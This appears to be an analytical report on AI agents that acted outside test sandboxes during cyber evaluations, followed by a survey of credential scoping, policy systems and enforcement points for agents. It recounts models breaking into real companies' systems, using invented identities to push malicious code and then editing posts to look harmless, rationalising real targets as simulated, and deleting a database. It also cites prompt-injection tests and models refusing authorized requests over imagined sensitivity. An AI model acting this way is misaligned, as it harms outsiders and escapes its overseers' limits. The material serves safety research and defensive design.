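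Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training runs. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that matched. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The second search is much better evidence than the first because it did not depend on anyone's guess about which tests were online. It found the four known cases again, but that doesn't show that it misses few incidents. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four cases looked like when it designed the search.

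### False beliefs about a simulation

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. In its view, the models had been told they were offline and reasonably assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the only one to stop on its own.

Anthropic changed its view in an assessment published on 9 September. It now attributes the incidents partly to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even though doing so could cause harm. Anthropic says it should not have drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them.

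Mythos 5 provides most of the evidence for this change. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay." It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labeled about 1% as real, had described 72% as part of the simulation, and had not considered whether the other 27% were real.

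The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the bias, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model did not. The copies also had not read a prompt saying the internet was unavailable. But the 72% are cases where the model did take a position, and its copies usually took a different one on the same kind of evidence.

Anthropic also replayed the run with altered evidence, starting from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model identified it as real from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. If the model's false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have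 changed the model's behavior more.

The model's answers to questions were also unreliable. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less and continued. Even an honest estimate of 5% would have been a poor reason to continue, because at that rate about 50 in 1,000 such runs would reach a real target.

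Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had included it in the exercise, when nobody had given permission. In replays, further evidence that the company was real did not change how often the model engaged with the company's site. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate from 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

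The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome may have been luck. This result supports Anthropic's warning in July that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. One possible cause is that models train mostly in simulated environments, so they tend to assume a simulation when unsure. In a few training tasks, Mythos 5 used that assumption to excuse actions such as paying with a colleague's card. Anthropic also regrets leaving some exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including ones that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises showed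 less biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), it averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

### Testing whether it would happen again

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of these incidents, so the company simulated them. The agent gets a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82%. Of the newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

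These percentages do not predict how often the models would misbehave at work, because the program that runs the test is designed to bring out bad behavior and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model correctly expressed a belief that at least some of what it encountered was fake, so the test cannot show whether the newer models would stop if the same systems were real.

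The difference between 82% and about 30% is more informative, because the models faced the same scenario. Anthropic still has reservations about ranking its models this way. In a separate replication modeled on the Hugging Face attack, every production model tested had a rate of zero, including Mythos 5, which therefore looks very dangerous in one simulation and safe in another. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

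### AISI and the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The institute tested seven models on two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations.

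In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model had also mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because names and keywords happened to match. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

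The instructions named the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not specify what agents could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This fits the pattern of impossible tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

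Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none. These counts suggest a real difference between Mythos 5 and the rest, though the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's run used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, so that run also depended partly on an earlier one.

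Ten of AISI's 122 runs is 8%, while the six runs in Anthropic's first search are about one in 23,500. This roughly 2,000-fold difference is not a measure of relative danger, because the two totals cover different kinds of runs. All of AISI's agents had internet access and faced one of two similar challenges, whereas Anthropic's total included every run, on any task, in which a model might have been able to get online.

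### Realism and risk

AISI had a sound reason for allowing internet access, because real attackers have it and an offline test can underestimate what a model would do for them. The institute says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

A real internet connection does not guarantee a more valid score. An agent can use it to look up answers, as earlier benchmarks showed, or spend its effort on something other than the skill under test. Mythos 5 used most of its run at Irregular trying to open accounts so that it could publish its package. The result of such a run provides little evidence about whether the model could have broken into the practice network.

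Testers could install the necessary tools in advance, or allow connections only to a short list of sites. Saxe suggests isolating the test environment completely. OpenAI's experience shows how hard partial isolation can be, since one service for installing software was enough of an opening. Complete isolation is safer but less realistic. That seems a good trade for most tests, because the people who bear the risk are outsiders who never agreed to it.

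The more closely a simulated company resembles a real one, the harder it is for an agent to tell from a system's appearance whether it is part of the simulation. In Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case and in OpenAI's, the fictional target shared a name with a real organization. An agent in that position needs to be told where the exercise ends. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still have applied after the configuration error made the statement "You do not have internet access" false. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to use instructions of that kind.

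### Operational and alignment explanations

The strongest evidence for an operational explanation is that several companies had the same accident. An OpenAI model in an Irregular test used a basic weakness to take over a real website that it mistook for its target. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a third party's system. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular calling this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta authorizes reduced safeguards in its tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that Anthropic's four cases were a problem in the supply of evaluations, not four independent model failures.

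Closing the connection would have prevented every incident at Irregular, but an open connection alone cannot explain why one model stopped after getting through it and another didn't. The software developer Willison (2026) relays Google's account that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May and ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Opus 4.7 also concluded that its target was real, but it continued in all four runs. The tasks and prompts may have differed, so this is not a clean comparison, and Gemini stopped only after it had broken in.

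An operational explanation also fits the other incidents less well. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, and AISI's agents used a connection for purposes that AISI had never considered. A false belief does not explain the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents knew that they were outside their task. Outside experts disagreed about how to describe the attack. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, replied in the same article that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do what it was asked. Adrien Carreira, an employee of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

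Experiments suggest that whether an agent stays within its boundaries depends on both the model and its instructions. In simulated software and data tasks that an agent could not finish within its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The tasks were the same, so the difference comes from the models. Instructions also had large effects. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's runs from points near its harmful actions and added a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of attempts. When the same reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%, so even a clear instruction had much less effect as the model went on working.

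If the test environments were the whole problem, fixing them should end the incidents. If the models are also at fault, similar behavior should appear outside tests, wherever an agent meets an obstacle and has more access than it needs. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack and the production safeguards are on. The PocketOS deletion gives some reason to doubt that view, because it began with a routine task and a credential that didn't work.

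## Deciding what an agent may do

An agent was able to delete PocketOS's database because a token created for managing web domains also gave access to storage volumes. Restricting a credential's scope in advance limits the damage from a bad choice, though it doesn't improve the agent's choices.

### From a list of tools to a credential

The online shop could scope its support agent in five steps:

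1. **List the tools.** A refund requires reading the ticket, looking up the payment and issuing the refund. It does not require a tool that runs arbitrary commands.
2. **Separate reading from writing and deleting.** The agent reads tickets and payments, writes refunds and deletes nothing.
3. **Name the resources.** The agent needs the payment for the order on this ticket, and no other payments.
4. **Set a lifetime.** Ten minutes is ample for one refund.
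5. **Issue the credential.** It goes to the harness, so the model never needs to see it.

A tool's name can mislead at step 2, as the Prisma command did in the July database reset.

Microsoft recommends similar steps in security guidance from July 2026. It advises companies to build roles around small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and to use separate roles for reading and writing. Each agent should have its own identity and a named human owner, and any extra privileges should expire when the workflow ends. The guidance also describes how an agent's permissions grow. A team gives the agent a broad read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds write access without redesigning the role.

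### Keys, scopes, short-lived tokens and capabilities

A *standing key* works until someone revokes it. It is usually a *bearer* credential, meaning anyone with a copy can use it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

*OAuth* is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application requests named scopes, such as `files:read`, and an authorization server issues a token containing them. Scopes usually name a type of action, so a scope that allows refunds would typically cover every order. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application describe the access it wants in more detail.

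A *short-lived token* expires after minutes or hours. A service can also bind it to a secret key held by the harness, so that a copy is useless without that key. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used a token that another company's agent had left in public, which this kind of binding is meant to prevent. However, the common binding method, DPoP, covers a request's address and type but not its body, as Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare. If someone changed an amount in the body from 4000 cents to 40000 after the harness had approved the call, the proof that the sender holds the key would still be valid.

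A *capability* is a token that gives its holder permission to take a particular action on a particular object. The idea dates from 1966. With capabilities, the Tymshare user who wanted debugging output would have had to give the compiler permission to write to the chosen file. The user had no such permission for the billing file, so the compiler could not have overwritten it on the user's behalf. Traditional capability systems rely on a program to hold its own permissions and pass on narrower ones. Noyan argues that a language-model agent should not be trusted to do this, and that a separate service should decide which permissions it gets.

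These types overlap. The shop could issue a token through OAuth that expires in ten minutes and names a single order.

### The refund at three widths

Suppose the shop has 1,000 refundable orders of $400 each, and the agent can write and run scripts with its credential. The agreed refund is still $40.

| Credential | Worst single call | Worst single script |
|---|---|---|
| Standing key for all orders and everything else in the account | Any action in the account, such as an unwanted payout | $400,000 in refunds, plus any other changes the key allows |
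| Token for refunds only | A $400 refund on the wrong order | $400,000 in refunds |
| Token for one order, valid for ten minutes | A $400 refund, $360 too much | The same $360 |

Limiting the credential to refunds prevents unwanted payouts but leaves the $400,000 loss possible. Limiting it to one named order reduces that loss to $360. In the earlier example, a script that refunded 1,000 orders on one ticket in 10,000 added $40,000 a month in expected losses. With one-order credentials, the same mistake would add about $36 a month. Ordinary overpayments would still cost $7,200 a month, because each of those refunds goes to the right order.

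The ten-minute lifetime contributes little to this result. It prevents someone from using a token they find the next day, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and could have finished before such a token expired.

Stripe's restricted keys set permissions by resource type, so the shop would probably have to build the one-order token itself. A small service could hold the Stripe key and accept a refund request only with a token for that order. The service should take the order number from the ticketing system, because an agent that supplied the number itself could misread the ticket and get a valid token for the wrong order. The agent must also be unable to reach the Stripe key or request tokens for other tickets.

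### Scoping by role or by task

Permissions set by role give a support agent access unrelated to the current ticket. Noyan explains that companies accepted this for employees because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and predict which permissions it needs before work starts.

Noyan's evaluation, published in September 2026, tested this idea on 600 invented tasks for six departments of a fictional company. Each task was labeled with the permissions it needed, from a list of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. Noyan fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given six examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

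| Method | Tasks given an unnecessary permission | Tasks denied a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Claude Haiku granted more permissions, so it blocked fewer tasks but left more unnecessary access. The small model took about fourteen minutes to train on one graphics processor. A company could therefore run it on its own machines and retrain it when its policy changes.

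Noyan also measured how much access each method removed, compared with giving every task all 15 permissions, and weighted dangerous permissions up to three times as heavily as minor ones. Role limits alone removed 27.9% of this weighted access, and combining them with RoBERTa-large removed 84.4%. This is good evidence that roles leave agents with far more access than single tasks need.

But the 84.4% reduction is a poor measure of how well the system works, because removing a necessary permission also counts as a reduction. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan's figures imply that a system without errors would score at most about 85%, since the tasks do need some permissions. The combined system came close to that score while denying something necessary on 23% of tasks. With 100 test tasks, the true rate could be from about 16% to 32%. At 23%, a shop with 1,000 tickets a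 month would have 230 that the agent could not finish without help.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a permission they needed, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. A fixed list of approved cases for outside email raised RoBERTa-large's precision to 0.94, but 18% of tasks still lacked a permission they needed.

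Some of the remaining errors come from how the permissions are defined. Unnecessary grants of database access made up 34% of RoBERTa-large's weighted excess. The list has only one permission for reading a database, whether the database holds product descriptions or salaries. Noyan expects more improvement from splitting such permissions than from a better model.

A third layer prohibited risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. It added nothing measurable when the classifier was working. Without the classifier, it reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6% but blocked 6 to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the prohibited pair, but lost it because their department was allowed both.

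All the tasks were harmless, and no agent carried any of them out. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how the classifier would respond to a task description an attacker had altered, and Noyan expects it to grant too much in that case. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, so a company that does different work might get worse results.

### Conseca and Progent

Two earlier systems write more detailed rules. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system developed at Google in which a language model writes a policy for each request. If the request is to answer urgent work emails, for example, the policy lets the agent write only to company addresses and forbids it to delete anything. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy.

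The model that writes the policy sees the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. It does not see the contents of emails, where an attacker could plant instructions (*prompt injection*). Conseca writes one policy per request, before the agent acts, like Noyan's own system. Noyan incorrectly describes Conseca as writing a policy each time the agent tries an action.

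In a trial with 20 office tasks, an agent completed 14 on average without restrictions, 12 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that banned all changes. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails. One planted email is not enough to estimate how often attacks would succeed. The exception shows a problem with fixing the scope in advance, because a policy writer that cannot read the emails cannot separate the requests the user would want carried out from the others.

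Progent, described by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, revises the scope as the agent works. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and may propose a new one after each tool result. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy can take effect automatically only if it allows nothing the old one prohibited. A program called a solver checks this condition mathematically, and any wider policy needs approval. In a shop, for example, the initial policy might allow the agent to read one ticket and refund any payment. Once the agent has looked up the order, the policy could automatically limit refunds to that order's payment. Allowing the agent to refund a second payment would then require approval.

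Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection in tasks such as banking and email, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the benefit came from limiting permissions before work started, since the initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

Shi and colleagues had the system approve every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the language model usually wrote good policies, but they do not test the solver's protection. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests review could be manageable, though a long task may involve many updates.

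*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on correct policies and that hostile tool results could loosen them. The solver can detect the loosening, but detection helps only if the approver refuses the change.

Both systems' results are now mainly of historical interest because the systems used older models, one Gemini 1.5 Pro and the other mostly GPT-4o. The results also cannot be ranked against Noyan's, because Noyan counted errors in predicted permissions, Tsai and Bagdasarian mainly counted completed tasks, and Shi and colleagues counted successful attacks. Nobody has run the three methods on the same tasks with current agents.

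### Whose authority the agent carries

An agent working for someone can use its own permissions, that person's permissions, or a mix of both. Microsoft warns that teams often fail to decide which, and that their logs then cannot show who authorized an action. The choice also affects what the agent can reveal. In the earlier salary example, the personnel database would have refused the request if the agent had used only the employee's permissions.

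Giving an agent everything its user can do is also risky, especially if the user shares a password. The service then cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. NIST reports that this kind of sharing has quickly become common. Silverlock proposes giving the agent only what several limits have in common:

scope = task template ∩ user's authority ∩ agent's own authority

The template lists what this kind of task needs, and the owners of the data can further restrict what the agent may do. Suppose the shop's template covers refunds on any order, but the clerk who starts the task may refund only clothing orders. The agent can then refund only clothing orders, even if its own account covers the whole shop.

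The support agent might pass the refund to a separate payment agent. An OAuth method called token exchange lets the support agent trade its token for a new one meant for the payment agent. The new token can record the whole chain, from the clerk to the support agent to the payment agent. However, the authorization server's policy determines what the token allows, so the payment agent could receive far too much access even if the chain is recorded perfectly. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is intended to help narrow authority as agents pass work along.

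Permissions are harder to set for an agent that serves several people at once. Silverlock gives the example of a shared agent working for Alice, who can see revenue figures, and Bob, who cannot. If the agent uses Alice's access to summarize a discussion, it may later reveal the figures to Bob. Giving Bob a saved answer that was prepared for Alice creates the same problem. The agent could use only the permissions both people have, but it would then be less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that solves the whole problem.

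### Current rules and standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which run on programs called MCP servers. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July version of its rules, makes authorization optional. Servers that use it over the web must accept only tokens issued for them and must not pass on any others. A ticketing server therefore must not forward the agent's token to the payment server and act there in the agent's name. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the confused deputy among the attacks developers should guard against.

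When an agent's token lacks a scope needed for a call, the server can reject the call and name the missing scope. The agent's software then requests a new token with the old scopes and the new one. The agent therefore keeps access it still needs during long tasks, but its permissions grow as it works. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, points out that an agent could delete a production database with a scope that the user granted three hours earlier. The protocol has no standard way for a server to require a person to confirm the deletion first.

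An MCP server may ask for different scopes depending on a call's arguments, but the protocol's rules do not require it to. Microsoft noted in April 2026 that the protocol has no built-in point for checking whether an agent may use a tool with particular arguments.

In Silverlock's design, by contrast, permissions can only shrink during a task. In one example, an accounting agent gets ten minutes to fetch a payment company's report, compare it with two ledgers and post a summary. It can also contact the company's support desk, but it loses that access once it has fetched the confidential report. If it then follows an instruction planted in a ledger and tries to send the account history to the support desk, the call fails. Work that needs the lost access has to start as a new task. The design is detailed, but Silverlock reports no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate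 tasks it interrupts.

NIST is still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for comments on basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task. Microsoft prefers a stable identity with temporary permissions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of them, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists a draft project description as future work. (The page now uses "SI," for "super intelligence," instead of "AI.")

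Other parts of the work are further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting access tokens. Internet standards groups are also working on agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identification was a recurring theme at their latest meeting in San Francisco. Companies can use OAuth and short-lived tokens while they wait for standards specific to agents.

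### Too loose and too tight

Even a perfectly scoped token can permit a harmful action. The one-order token allows a $400 refund as well as a $40 one unless there is also a limit on the amount. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a seller tricking a shopping agent into choosing its product over an equally permissible one.

Permissions that may each look low-risk can be dangerous in combination. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code. Together, these connections let the agent combine information and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. A reviewer who approves each permission separately would miss the combined risk.

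A tight scope fails when the task needs something the scope's writer didn't foresee. The customer with the scratched item might have received it as a replacement under a second order number, which the agent's token does not cover. In the Conseca trial, some tasks failed because the policy prohibited steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent could not find another way to continue.

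A missing permission gives an attacker nothing to use, so Noyan treats it as the safer error. However, an agent that lacks a permission may look for a way around the restriction. When a credential did not work, the PocketOS agent went looking for another. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a weakness or find a forgotten credential. If the shop leaves its Stripe key in a file the agent can read, an agent whose token covers only one order could use that key for the second.

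The wording of a refusal may matter too. When Progent blocks a call, its default message is "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task." This is reasonable if every tool is subject to the policy. But when users run Progent as a separate program between the agent and its tools, it cannot control tools built into the agent. It would be safer to tell the agent to stop and request the missing permission. Anthropic's replays suggest that this could work, since the model quit its broken task once it was allowed to.

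## Enforcing permissions at the moment of action

A token limited to one order still allows a $400 refund when the shop agreed to $40. To prevent that, a program has to compare the amount in the call with the agreed amount before the money moves. The shop could put this check in several places, which differ in what information is available and which actions pass through them.

| Place | Information available | What it can stop | What it misses |
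|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | Only what its author knew beforehand | Nothing by force | Any call the model makes anyway |
| **Model's own judgment** | The conversation, but often not who wrote each part | Any call, by not making it | Its own mistakes, and requests from people without authority |
| **Harness** | The tool, its arguments and any records the developers connect | Calls that go through the harness | What a script does once it starts, and requests sent by another route |
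| **Operating system's sandbox** | The files, programs and connections a command uses | Access to any of these | Harmful use of something the agent may access |
| **Network** | The destination, and the contents if a proxy can decrypt them | Connections to unapproved sites | Harmful requests to approved sites |
| **Receiving service** | The credential, the request and the service's own records | Any request to that service, by any route | The reason for the request, and effects elsewhere |

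Most of these controls would allow the $400 refund. The sandbox treats it as an ordinary connection, the network filter has to let the agent reach Stripe, and Stripe accepts any amount up to the original charge. The harness can catch it, but only if the developers connect the harness to the ticketing system. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent sent the request with `curl`, so a harness that checked only its own hosting functions would have missed it. A network filter that blocked Railway's API would have stopped it, and so would a confirmation step at Railway.

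A check can err by allowing an action it should have stopped (a *missed action*) or by stopping one it should have allowed (a *false block*). Written safety instructions miss many actions under attack. When Microsoft relied on them alone, more than a quarter of its 45 adversarial prompts got an agent to break them. Microsoft chose the prompts itself and was introducing a toolkit that enforces rules in code, so the figure is weak evidence of how often instructions fail in ordinary use. Still, it is far too high to treat written instructions as a barrier.

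### The reference monitor

The standard description of a trustworthy check comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to take it over. Anderson's panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. It has three requirements:

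1. The system must always invoke it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson applied these to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had repeatedly broken in. Anderson also warned that a failed break-in attempt would prove little, because other flaws might remain.

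For an agent, the untrusted program is the model together with any code it writes. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes *ARM*, a design that puts a proxy between the model and its MCP server. The proxy runs in a separate process, so the agent cannot edit its rules, and it applies four layers of fixed checks, any of which can refuse a call. The paper assumes that the proxy is the only route to the tools. If an agent can run commands and finds a key in a file, it can reach the tools without going through the proxy, and the first requirement is no longer met.

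The third requirement is difficult because a harness is usually a large program that changes often. *Agenra* (2026) keeps the decision in a small core written in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and includes such proofs for the core's functions. The proofs establish that the monitor follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. The monitor cannot enforce a requirement that the policy omits. If someone has tampered with the company directory, the monitor can follow its rules when looking up a recipient and still approve the wrong address.

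### One decision in Agentao

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, publish the full decision procedure of a working harness. Each tool call ends in one of three results: allow, deny, or ask a person. The harness goes through these steps and stops at the first that gives a result:

1. Deny the call if it is on a built-in list of unsafe actions.
2. Deny it if the session is read-only and the tool does not carry a read-only mark.
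3. Deny it if it matches a prohibition for this particular run.
4. Apply the first matching rule set by the host, which is the application that contains the agent. The rule can allow, deny or ask.
5. Apply the first matching rule of the session's general mode, such as one that permits edits only within a project.
6. If nothing has matched, ask a person when the tool carries a mark that requires confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

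Suppose the shop has marked its refund tool as requiring confirmation and has also written a host rule that allows refunds on the current ticket's order. The agent then requests a refund of 40000 cents on that order. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 applies, and the host rule allows the call at step 4. The harness never reaches step 6, so the host rule cancels the confirmation requirement and nobody confirms the refund.

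Agentao's rules can examine a call's arguments, so the shop can fix this by prohibiting, at step 3, any refund that differs from the agreed amount. Prohibitions for a run come before the host's rules so that a broad permission cannot override them.

The procedure also depends on how people mark the tools. The Prisma comparison command's name suggests that it is read-only. If a developer had marked it that way, it would have passed step 2 and could still have emptied the database. At step 6, a tool runs if nobody has marked it and no rule mentions it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, refusing anything that nobody has explicitly permitted.

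One of Agentao's examples is a support agent that may send a customer a reply only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The harness enforces that threshold exactly, but the model supplies the confidence as an argument, so a wrong reply still passes if the model reports a confidence of 0.9 or more. A refund check has the same weakness if it takes the agreed amount from the agent's own summary of the ticket.

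When Agentao denies a call, its denial message instructs the model not to attempt the same thing by other means. This is better than Progent's suggestion to try other tools, but it is still only an instruction. Jin and colleagues do not measure how often the harness makes either kind of error, and they say it offers no formal guarantee of safety.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Many harnesses have no such procedure and leave the model to decide whether a request is authorized. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines what information four of these harnesses give the model, then tests how well models make that decision.

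The four harnesses, OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SecLawAI and IronClaw, are related open-source programs that connect agents to chat channels and tools. They may check whether a message can reach the agent, but after that the model gets plain text. None of them gives the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender may do. SecLawAI adds a chat number and the sender's first name, which it does not verify. IronClaw keeps a user identifier to separate customers' data, but drops it before the text reaches the model. OpenClaw reserves some tools for its owner. Its security policy describes it as a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and leaving out the sender's identity and permissions is reasonable for that use. In a channel that several people share, the model has to guess who sent a message and what that person may do. In the code they traced, Siu and colleagues found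 no check that compared a tool call with the sender's permissions or with the source of the text that prompted it.

The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios, all set in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in a pair have the same request, document, tool and target, but differ in one fact that means the agent should act in one and refuse in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's author is a verified employee in one scenario and an unverified outsider in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it acts when authorized and refuses when not, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

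There are three kinds of pairs, with 45 of each. In the first, a user asks for something they may or may not have permission to do. In the second, which includes the memo, a document's author is either trusted or not. In the third, a document from a trusted colleague contains a request that the session's permissions may or may not cover, which tests whether the model mistakes a trustworthy source for permission.

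Siu and colleagues ran ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different amounts of information. A source label shows who wrote each document and whether the harness verified that author. A permission list shows the actions allowed in the session.

| What the model gets | Authorized requests completed | Unauthorized requests refused | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
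| Neither | 61.0% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| Source labels | 63.2% | 54.4% | 20.1% |
| Permission list | 61.0% | 83.3% | 45.9% |
| Both | 62.9% | 85.6% | 49.3% |
| Both, with perfect blocking added | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

Without labels or permissions, the model sees the same input in both halves of a pair, so it can pass only by answering that input in two different ways. The 5.8% therefore does not measure judgment. The model got 4.7% of pairs exactly backwards, nearly as many as it got right, as random variation would produce. The rise to 49% shows that models can use the missing information when a harness supplies it.

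Almost all of that rise came from the models refusing more unauthorized requests. The share of authorized requests they completed hardly changed. Siu and colleagues looked at 500 of the failures on authorized requests. In 22%, the model objected that the material was sensitive, for example because it was personnel data, without mentioning who had permission to use it. In 12%, it claimed that an authorization was missing, although the harness had not reported one missing.

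Blocking cannot repair these failures, because an enforcement point can act only on calls the model has made. If the support agent treats payment data as too sensitive to touch and never calls the refund tool, the enforcement point has no call to approve or reject, and the customer does not get the $40. The harness could make the call itself only if it could work out which refund was due, and software that could do that would make the agent unnecessary. With perfect blocking, a pair passes whenever the model completes the authorized half, so the score equals the completion rate of 62.9%.

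Perfect blocking alone would have scored nearly as well, at 61.0%, because the models completed that share of authorized requests without any labels or permission lists. Adding this information to a perfect check raises the score by about two points on average, but the gain is much larger for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.9% of authorized requests without the information and 60.0% with it.

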